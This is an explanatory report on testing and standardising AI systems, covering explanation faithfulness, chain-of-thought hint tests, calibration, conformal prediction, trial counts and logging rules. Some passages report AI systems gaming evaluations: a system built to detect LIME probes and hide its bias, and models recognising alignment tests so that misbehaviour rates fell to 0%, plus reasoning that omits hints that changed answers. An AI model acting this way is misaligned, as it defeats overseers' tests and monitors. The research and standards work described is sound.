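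The explanations have brought no overall benefit, and the cashiers now miss more mistakes. A questionnaire might still show that the cashiers like the explanations. A standard should require separate results for correct and incorrect outputs, and shouldn't accept satisfaction ratings as a substitute. ISO/IEC seems aware of the danger, since the draft of TS 6254 has annex headings on over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion".

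Human studies are slow and expensive, and their results apply only to people like the participants. A supplier could run one at launch and use cheaper measures for updates, provided it has shown that those measures correlate with the human results.

### Explanations that look right

The best-known evidence that an explanation can look right and be wrong comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model. The researchers proposed two tests that any such method ought to pass:

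1. Replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and draw the map again. A map that stays the same cannot depend on anything the model learned.
2. Shuffle the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shirt may carry the label "boot", and train a new model until it has memorised them. A map that looks the same for both models cannot show how pictures relate to their correct labels.

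Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps didn't change however much of the network the researchers randomized. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed. A third group of methods fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values was gone. Someone judging by eye would probably have missed the difference. An ordinary edge detector, which finds outlines without using a model, produced strikingly similar pictures, so people who admired the maps had been responding to the bird's outline.

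These tests suit a standard well because they need few resources and a method can clearly fail them. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, possibly in a misleading way.

Other explanation methods have the same problem as saliency maps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several newer ways of studying networks, including some based on cause and effect, can produce plausible explanations of random, untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and, because of a statistical error, found "activity" related to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and an explicit alternative to test it against. A standard based on this advice would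 require testers to run every explanation method on a scrambled copy of the model too, and to report both results.

Suppliers can also cheat on tests that use explanation methods such as LIME, which feeds a model many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Phillips and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built a system that detected the altered copies and returned harmless outputs for them, so the explanations hid its bias. Testers who can only send the model such queries might never notice, which is another reason to secure access to its internals.

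### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and may also be the easiest to trust too much. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways it can be unfaithful. It can include reasoning that the model didn't use, or leave out something that affected the answer.

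To test for omissions, researchers plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue to one of the answers, such as a remark that the user favours B. If the model changes its answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the clue:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence ÷ all answers the hint changed

Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted the influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. With 498 questions, each asked once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, that took:

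12 × 498 × 7 = 41,832 runs

The hints changed 10,276 answers. How often models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

These figures depend too much on the test method for a standard to set a single pass mark. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a model could pass or fail a 60% requirement depending on the scoring method. The result also depends on which text the testers score. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Final answers tend to be shorter, which may account for part of the gap, but a user who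 sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A standard could at least require results for each kind of hint, a published scoring method, and a statement of which text the testers scored.

To test whether a model used its written reasoning, a tester has to change that reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors and observes the effect. If a model has written "12 × 15 = 180", a tester can change the result to 190 and let the model continue. A final answer that still depends on 180 suggests that the model didn't use the written step. But the model may have noticed the error and corrected it, which most users would want, so testers need to read some of these cases before counting them as failures.

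Researchers are also comparing a model's written reasoning with what happens inside the model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the computation behind each piece of reasoning into words, then train a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is unfaithful. A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the computation if the text usually reveals the behaviour that matters, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This supports using written reasoning as an alarm, but not giving it to a refused applicant as the reason for the refusal.

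### How far the research has come

Most of these indirect tests would be unnecessary if researchers could read a network's workings directly, but they cannot yet do so. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

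One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A pass on a hint test may therefore not apply to the next model.

Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe another's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct that state from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had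 recognised a test without mentioning it, and the researchers confirmed these by other means. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a description could help the second model while misleading a human reader. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one early image network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding individual neurons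 is not the same as explaining why a bank refused a particular loan, and a standard written now shouldn't assume that anyone can explain such a decision by a large model.

### Simple models, or no explanation at all

Cynthia Rudin argues for using simple models instead of explaining opaque ones. As Phillips and colleagues summarise her case, anyone making high-stakes decisions should avoid an opaque model unless they can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate. A short list of rules or a points system is its own explanation, so no separate explanation can misrepresent it. Rudin denies that simple models have to be less accurate, though many researchers believe that simplicity reduces accuracy.

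She is probably right about many decisions based on a table of facts, such as loans. A standard could apply her argument by requiring suppliers of complex models to report the difference in accuracy between their model and a simple one. If a neural network predicts repayment correctly for 84.0% of 10,000 applicants and a points system for 83.5%, the network is right about 50 more people. The bank would then have to justify using a model it cannot explain to get those 50 extra correct predictions. Suppliers have little reason to make the simple model as accurate as they can, so an independent team should build it or at least review it.

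Her argument is harder to apply to pictures, because nobody can write down rules for what a pear looks like. Simple types of model can also grow too complex. A decision tree with 500 branches is legible in principle, but no customer will read it, so testers should try forward simulation on simple types of model too.

The opposite reply is to test only outcomes. NIST accepts that not every AI system needs to provide explanations. Phillips and colleagues reviewed the psychological research and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable, yet we still let doctors and judges make decisions. If the scale only identifies fruit, measuring its error rate on a random sample is enough, and an explanation would add little for the customer.

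Outcome tests are weaker evidence when a model can recognise them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become better at detecting tests. After researchers partly suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate was about 8%. They could correct the result only because they partly understood the model's internals.

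Outcome tests also do not help a person dispute a single decision, because an overall error rate of 1% does not show whether that decision was one of the errors. US credit law and EU data-protection law already require organisations to give people some information about the reasoning behind certain decisions. A standard could let a supplier leave out explanations if the supplier declares this and shows that nobody needs them for the stated use. The supermarket could show this for a scale that prints prices, but not for one whose output is used to send a guard after customers.

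## How should tests measure and report uncertainty?

Under NIST's fourth principle, a system should operate only when it is confident enough, which helps only if people can rely on the confidence it states. If the supermarket's scale displays "pear, 95%", the 95% expresses the model's uncertainty about that one output. The 96.5% in the supplier's test report is uncertain in a different way, because testing a different 2,000 items would have given a slightly different figure. A standard needs rules for both, because cashiers rely on the model's confidence when they decide whether to check an item, and the chain relies on the tester's figure when it decides whether to buy.

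### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

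ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the scale gives 1,000 answers. It states 95% confidence for 600 of them, and 90% of those are right. It states 70% for the other 400, and 75% of those are right. With two bins:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.05

With a single bin, the average confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85, and 840 of the 1,000 answers are right:

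ECE = |0.84 − 0.85| = 0.01

The answers are the same, but overconfidence in one group nearly cancels underconfidence in the other. A supplier allowed to choose the bins can therefore cut the reported error by four-fifths without changing the model.

Using very many bins causes the opposite problem. If a bin holds ten answers at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model will often get eight or ten of them right instead of nine, and the average gap from chance alone is about 0.07. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. She adds that ECE uses only the confidence in the top answer. Two models may assign the same confidence to "no creature" on the road, while one gives most of the remaining probability to a person and the other to an animal. A self-driving car should perhaps react differently to these two outputs, but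 ECE treats them as identical. Testers can address this by checking the probabilities for each class separately.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error, however many answers testers collect. Many models give confidence to several decimal places. If a model gives 73.12% only once, testers see one right or wrong answer at that level and cannot work out a rate from it. To estimate one, they have to assume that answers at nearby levels, such as 73.11% and 73.13%, are about equally likely to be right.

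Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that needs no bins. Testers sort the answers by confidence, subtract the confidence from each outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and multiply each result by its neighbour's. These products average about zero in a calibrated model, and about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 in a model that is five percentage points overconfident throughout. On average the measure never overstates the squared calibration error, but it can understate it if the errors vary sharply between nearby confidence levels. The formula that guarantees an estimate within 0.0025, with 95% confidence, requires about 1.5 million answers. It assumes the worst case, and about 5,000 answers would usually be enough when the model's confidence is near 90%.

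### Calibrated and useless

The scale could get a calibration error of zero by reporting 84% confidence for every answer, since 84% of its answers are right, but its confidence would then be useless for choosing which answers to check. If the cashiers have time to check 400 of the 1,000 items, they can check the 400 that the scale marked 70% and find 100 of the 160 mistakes. If every item were marked 84%, they would have to choose at random and would find about 64.

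The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer with a stated confidence of 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so lower scores are better. The table gives both measures for the same 1,000 answers at different levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
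|---|---|---|
| 95% for 600 answers, 70% for 400 | 0.05 | 0.1315 |
| 84% for every answer | 0 | 0.1344 |
| 90% for the 600, 75% for the 400 | 0 | 0.1290 |

The constant 84% prediction is perfectly calibrated but has the worst Brier score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, uses the Brier score as one of its main measures and treats ECE as secondary, because a constant, uninformative predictor could otherwise look strong.

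The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards stating the true probability. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, stating 75% gives an expected score of 0.1875, while stating 95% gives 0.2275. However, the score also depends on how hard the questions are. A score of 0.13 may be excellent on one test and poor on another, so testers should report it beside the score of a model that always states the average accuracy.

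### A list instead of a percentage

Conformal prediction gives the user a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For the scale and a target of 90%, the simplest version, called split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Take 999 labelled items that played no part in training, and run the model on them.
2. Give each item a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct name. A high score means that the model thought the correct name unlikely.
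3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new item, list every name whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every name with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new item 0.55 for pear, 0.30 for apple and 0.10 for quince, the scale displays "pear or apple".

The guarantee rests on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 1,000 items (the 999 and the new one) were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new item's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. Items drawn at random from the same shop meet the assumption. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) emphasises that the argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model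 produces long lists. A list of all 40 products always contains the right one, so a standard that sets a minimum coverage should also limit the average length of the lists.

The 90% is an average over cases. Suppose 95% of the items are common fruit, and their lists contain the right name 92% of the time. The other 5% are exotic fruit, with a rate of only 52%. The guarantee still holds:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

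The 90% coverage guarantee is of little benefit to a customer with a dragon fruit. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration items, the true coverage of a particular scale will usually be within about two percentage points of 90%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can usefully guarantee 90% for every single picture when inputs vary continuously, as photographs practically do. For any picture and any name, such as "lime", there could be a shop almost identical to the real one where that exact picture turns up once in a billion items and always shows a lime. A method that works everywhere has to put "lime" on the list for that picture at least 90% of the time in that shop. Its calibration data would almost certainly look the same in both shops, so it has to do the same in the real one. The argument works for every name, so the lists would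 have to contain nearly everything.

Coverage is easier to guarantee for groups. If the supplier calculates a separate threshold for exotic fruit, coverage for that group is also at least 90% on average. Each group needs at least nine examples, because with fewer the method has to list all 40 products. A standard could require coverage for each group that matters to the buyer, with the groups named before the test.

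### Confidence in new conditions

Exchangeability fails when the conditions change. If the supplier set the threshold using only unbagged items, the 90% doesn't apply in a shop where items are in plastic bags. Ordinary calibration has the same problem.

The most common way to correct a model's confidence is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, and choose the number that gives the best fit on labelled examples. Dividing by more than 1 lowers the confidence without changing the top answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that classify satellite images, choosing the number on clear images and then adding heavy cloud. For models pretrained on Earth-observation data, the calibration error was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. Combining several models helped somewhat. Replacing the final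 stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that tends to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

An earlier study of image classifiers, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), found that such corrections worked well on familiar and slightly damaged images but sometimes made calibration worse under severe damage. This suggests that a calibration figure from clean data shows very little about how reliable a system's confidence is in fog, and that a standard should require separate figures for each condition in the operating domain, which for the scale includes bags.

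### How well do language models judge their own answers?

A language model can state its confidence in words, and several studies have compared this stated confidence with how often the model is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

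The study varied difficulty precisely by having the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models gave a 34.2% chance that their guess was within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. Across all four ranges, the average calibration error was 0.037 for models built to reason step by step and 0.150 for ordinary chat models. This matters for a standard because a supplier could mix easy and hard questions until the average overconfidence disappears, and reporting results by level of difficulty would expose that.

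ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. With four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The volunteer was right on 70.5% of the questions and the Gemini model on 82.7%. Always stating those averages would have given scores of about 0.208 and 0.143, so the volunteer gained much more from knowing which answers were doubtful. One volunteer is a very small sample, of course.

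Stated confidence is less accurate on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Its confidence was still useful for ranking the problems, as it solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%).

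The gap probably overstates how overconfident the model is in general, because the model chose the problems using its own estimates, which favours estimates that are too high. Nine solutions to open problems is also a remarkable result. But the study shows why a standard should include separate measures of calibration and ranking. A laboratory could reasonably use this model's confidence to decide which problem to try first, but would be badly wrong to plan for 54 solutions.

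### How sure is the tester?

For a measured rate, the usual way to express uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeated the whole test many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A common approximation is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of trials)

For the scale, this gives 96.5% ± 0.8 points, or 95.7% to 97.3%.

The formula breaks down when the test produces no failures, which is exactly the result that makers of safety-critical systems hope for. It then gives 0% ± 0, as if a perfect score on ten items proved that the system never fails. A better method starts from the chance that a bad system gets through. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is:

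(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. A system with exactly that rate should then have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8

The test needs 29,956 independent trials without a failure to put the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at one in 10,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss a simple approximation, the rule of three, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n, which gives 30,000 trials for the same target.

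Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 trials. Its maker cannot then add a few more trials and count the result as a pass. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 trials for the same confidence, and the testers have to choose that plan beforehand. Repeated attempts are a worse problem. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 passes the zero-failure test 5% of the time, so a supplier who runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to show the buyer.

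Evidence gathered before a test can reduce the number of trials needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method for self-driving vehicles called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, along with a lower bound on the rate. Many probability distributions fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. If prior confidence is fairly high, this can reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. The difficulty is then justifying the 90% figure with design reviews or earlier tests, and a standard that allows the method should require that justification in writing.

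### Trials that fail together

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the supplier collects 30,000 photographs by filming 300 items and saving 100 frames of each. If the scale gets either all the frames of an item right or all of them wrong, the test contains only 300 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3/300, or one failure in 100, which is a hundred times higher than the supplier's claim.

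Usually the frames agree only partly. Survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between them. With 100 frames and a correlation of only 0.1:

30,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 2,750

That is enough to show that the failure rate is below roughly one in 900. Testing 1,000 new items would help far more than adding frames of the same fruit, which would provide little new information.

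A test without failures gives no direct evidence of how failures cluster, so the assessor has to make an assumption about clustering. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes that assumption explicit by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown and having the assessor state how likely positive and negative dependence are.

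When a test does produce failures, testers can use established methods to account for grouped results. Defence testers often use mixed-effects models, which Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* calls the standard technique for grouped data. The simplest kind gives each day of testing its own deviation from the overall average, so 500 trials on one foggy day don't count as 500 separate pieces of evidence about fog. *Blind Spots* (2026) studies AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. It draws whole tasks at random, with all their repeated attempts, 1,000 times over, and bases its intervals on how much the results vary. Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for their nine solutions in 87 problems, but warn that some problems were not independent. One method solved three linked problems and another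 solved two, so the interval should probably be wider.

### NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026 NIST published guidance on this kind of uncertainty in tests of language models. AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark represents.

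Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model answers each one ten times. It is right every time on 140 of them and wrong every time on the other 60. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with practically no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. Its generalised accuracy is also about 70%, but with a margin of:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

Another 200 similar questions could easily have given 65% or 75%. Running the test again reduces only the uncertainty from inconsistent answers, and here there is none.

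Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy on simulated data and on results from 22 advanced language models. The models were tested on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). The simplest method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, this method makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond much too wide. It is valid for generalised accuracy, and asking each question more than once makes that estimate more precise. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who picked the higher-scoring model of such a pair might have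 been relying on a lead that came from the choice of questions.

The document also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple one looks like this:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The evaluator assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, estimates its width from the results, and averages p over the curve to get generalised accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave accuracy figures similar to those from the simpler methods, with the narrowest intervals.

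The extra precision depends on the extra assumptions. If the benchmark has two clumps of questions, very easy and very hard, a single bell curve is the wrong shape and the narrow interval may be misleading. NIST says GLMMs offer some ways to check this. Generalised accuracy also describes the wider set of questions only if the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample from it. No formula can ensure that, and benchmark writers seldom choose questions that way.

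GLMMs also give evaluators information about the questions. Chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. These averages don't show that the models changed their answers to the same question more often on the arguments, while more of the variation on the tables came from differences between questions. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer might therefore help more with the arguments.

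Britain's AI Security Institute has developed a related framework, HiBayES, for results with several levels, such as repeated attempts at each question and multiple questions within each subject. The institute argues that conventional analysis can make models look more or less capable than they are. Two government institutes have now developed similar methods, but neither has made them compulsory.

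### What a test report should state

Standards bodies have only started to address uncertainty. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005, published as DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has 12 clauses of requirements and recommendations on statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence, which take up about four pages. The calibration metrics are only in an informative annex. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, from a research institute that helped write the specification, recommends it as a foundation for practice. A later proposal for an international document, BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, pointed out that existing standards, including the robustness series ISO/IEC 24029, do not cover uncertainty in detail. ISO/IEC registered the project as TS 25223 in August 2024.

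A standard could require a table showing the number of answers and the accuracy in each band of model confidence, with the bands fixed before the test. Readers could then calculate the calibration error and see where the model is overconfident. The report should also give the Brier score, the Brier score for always stating the average, and separate results for each important condition. For a language model, it should include the exact wording used to ask for the confidence, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect how the question was asked.

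The report should give the number of trials and failures in the test, the confidence interval and the method used to calculate it. It should state what counts as one trial and which trials share an item, a day or a site. It should name the wider population the result is meant to describe, or state that the result applies only to the cases tested. It should also disclose the planned number of trials and every earlier run, including failed ones. For the scale, a good entry might read: "1,930 of 2,000 different unbagged items correct, one photograph each, drawn at random from three shops; 96.5%, 95% interval 95.7% to 97.3%; first and only run."

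The acceptance criterion should then apply to the worse end of the interval. The scale still passes on unbagged items, because the lower end, 95.7%, is above the required 95%. If it had scored the same 96.5% on only 200 items, the interval would run from about 94% to 99%, and the supplier would have to test more fruit.

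## What must be traceable, and how is it recorded?

A result such as "1,930 of 2,000 items correct" loses most of its value if nobody can tell a year later which version of the model produced it or which requirement the testers were checking. Someone has to record these details at the time, because few of them can be recovered afterwards.

In February 2020 the US Defense Department made traceability one of its five ethical principles for AI. The principle requires that relevant staff understand the technology, how developers build it and how people operate it, and that the methods, data sources and design documents be open to audit. It covers development well, but it doesn't list the records to keep or mention records of individual outputs.

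### Four chains of records

A complete set of records makes four chains, each of which answers a different question after a failure.

| Chain | What to record | Who records it, and when | Question after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement to test and result | Each requirement, the tests that check it, the version tested, the result | The test team, when it plans and runs each test | Did anyone test for this, and did the system pass? |
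| Model to data | The datasets behind the model, their sources, labels and filtering | The data team, when it collects, labels or removes anything | Did the model learn this from bad data? |
| Version to change and retest | What changed, why, who approved it, which tests the team repeated | The developer, at every release | What differs from the version that worked? |
| Output to circumstances | Time, input, model version, score, who acted on the output | The system, automatically, and staff for their own decisions | What happened in this case, and who decided? |

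To find out why the scale flagged 40 customers on one Saturday, the investigator would probably start with the outputs. Suppose the log shows that 34 of the 40 had entered red onions, and that all the flags came from model version 3.2. A week earlier the shop was still running version 3.1. According to the change record, the supplier had retrained the model on the Thursday to add three products. The data record lists 600 new photographs from a contractor, and a check of them finds 90 red onions labelled as avocados.

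The contract allowed one false flag per 1,000 items, or about one a day in this shop. The supplier had tested version 3.1 against that limit. Nobody noticed the problem because, after the update, the supplier repeated only the test of naming accuracy.

The supplier can also follow the chains in the other direction. Once it knows the contractor's labels are wrong, it can look up every model trained on them and every shop that runs one of those models, much as a food company traces a bad batch.

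Traceability requires all the records to identify a model in the same way. File names are a poor choice because a team can easily give two files the same name. A cryptographic hash is safer. A program calculates this short string of characters from the contents of a file, and altering a single parameter produces a completely different string. If the hash in Saturday's log matches the one in the test report, the shop was almost certainly running the model that the testers examined. Converting the model to run on different hardware changes its hash, so engineers have to record the conversion too.

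### Rules on logging

EU law covers part of the output chain. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically while they operate. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and significant modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

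Article 12 lists specific log contents for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, but not for other uses like credit scoring. The biometric logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, which went out for public enquiry from late May to August 2026, is supposed to supply the missing detail. The text sent to DIN and the other national standards bodies defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12. The logs must be good enough to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that the provider or an authority can verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition is much narrower than the American principle. A bank could meet it without recording where its training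 data came from, although other parts of the AI Act deal with data.

The draft's broad definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If the bank's model normally receives a credit report with each application, a missing report is an event. A log of only the reports received would not include it.

Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability a system needs based on the hazardous situations the system could create. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify and attribute the harm. That may be much longer than the Act's general minimum of six months. For example, an applicant who lost a house because of a wrong refusal might discover the error only after 14 months, and by then a bank that followed the minimum could have deleted the evidence.

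prEN 18229-1 refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for the technical side of logging. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard contains the technical specification and the European one connects it to the law. Neither was final in June 2026, although ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its last draft stage.

DIN and other national bodies could vote on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 until February 2026. That draft sorts the events that trigger a log entry into three groups: normal operation (such as a software error), automated monitoring (such as an input from outside the system's domain) and human oversight (such as an operator's intervention). It includes an example data structure but, as VDE notes, no compulsory format, so an investigator combining logs from two suppliers may have to do a lot of work converting between formats.

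Its introduction concedes that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. That is awkward, because nobody can go back and log last Saturday. One remedy is to keep the raw inputs for a while, and whether this is practical depends on the system. At one byte per number, a photograph from the scale takes up 30 kilobytes, so six months of photographs need:

1,000 a day × 180 days × 30 kB = 5.4 GB

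A car with eight cameras, each taking 30 one-megapixel colour pictures a second, produces about 2.6 terabytes of data an hour before compression, so its makers have to decide beforehand which moments to keep, such as the 30 seconds around any hard braking.

### NIST's documentation draft

Logs are of little use to a buyer who hasn't yet installed anything, but public documents about the model and its data can help. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides NIST's draft of a standard for these documents. It has one template for datasets, with seven main fields, and one for models, with eight. Organisations can add a "profile", which divides the fields into smaller ones and may make some of them stricter. The draft includes a default profile for each template. For models, the status of the main fields is as follows.

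| Field | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
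| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

A supplier can therefore conform to either version without publishing any test results. The default profile for datasets is stricter. It requires the provider to describe what the dataset contains and how it built the dataset and, if the dataset has a defined task, to report the results of quality checks. So the supplier of the scale would have to report quality checks on a published set of fruit photographs, but not the error rate of the model it trained on them.

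NIST kept the requirements light because the templates have to suit a university's small dataset as well as a large company's chatbot, and because the draft allows a certification scheme to turn recommendations into requirements. A buyer can also do this in a contract, and should do so for the recommendations on test results.

A supplier that does report its tests puts them in the evaluation field. For the scale, the entries might be:

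- Method: a program compared the model's answers with labels from two members of staff.
- Evaluation data: a link to a separate document on the 2,000 test items, which follows the dataset template.
- Result for naming unbagged fruit: 1,930 of 2,000 correct.
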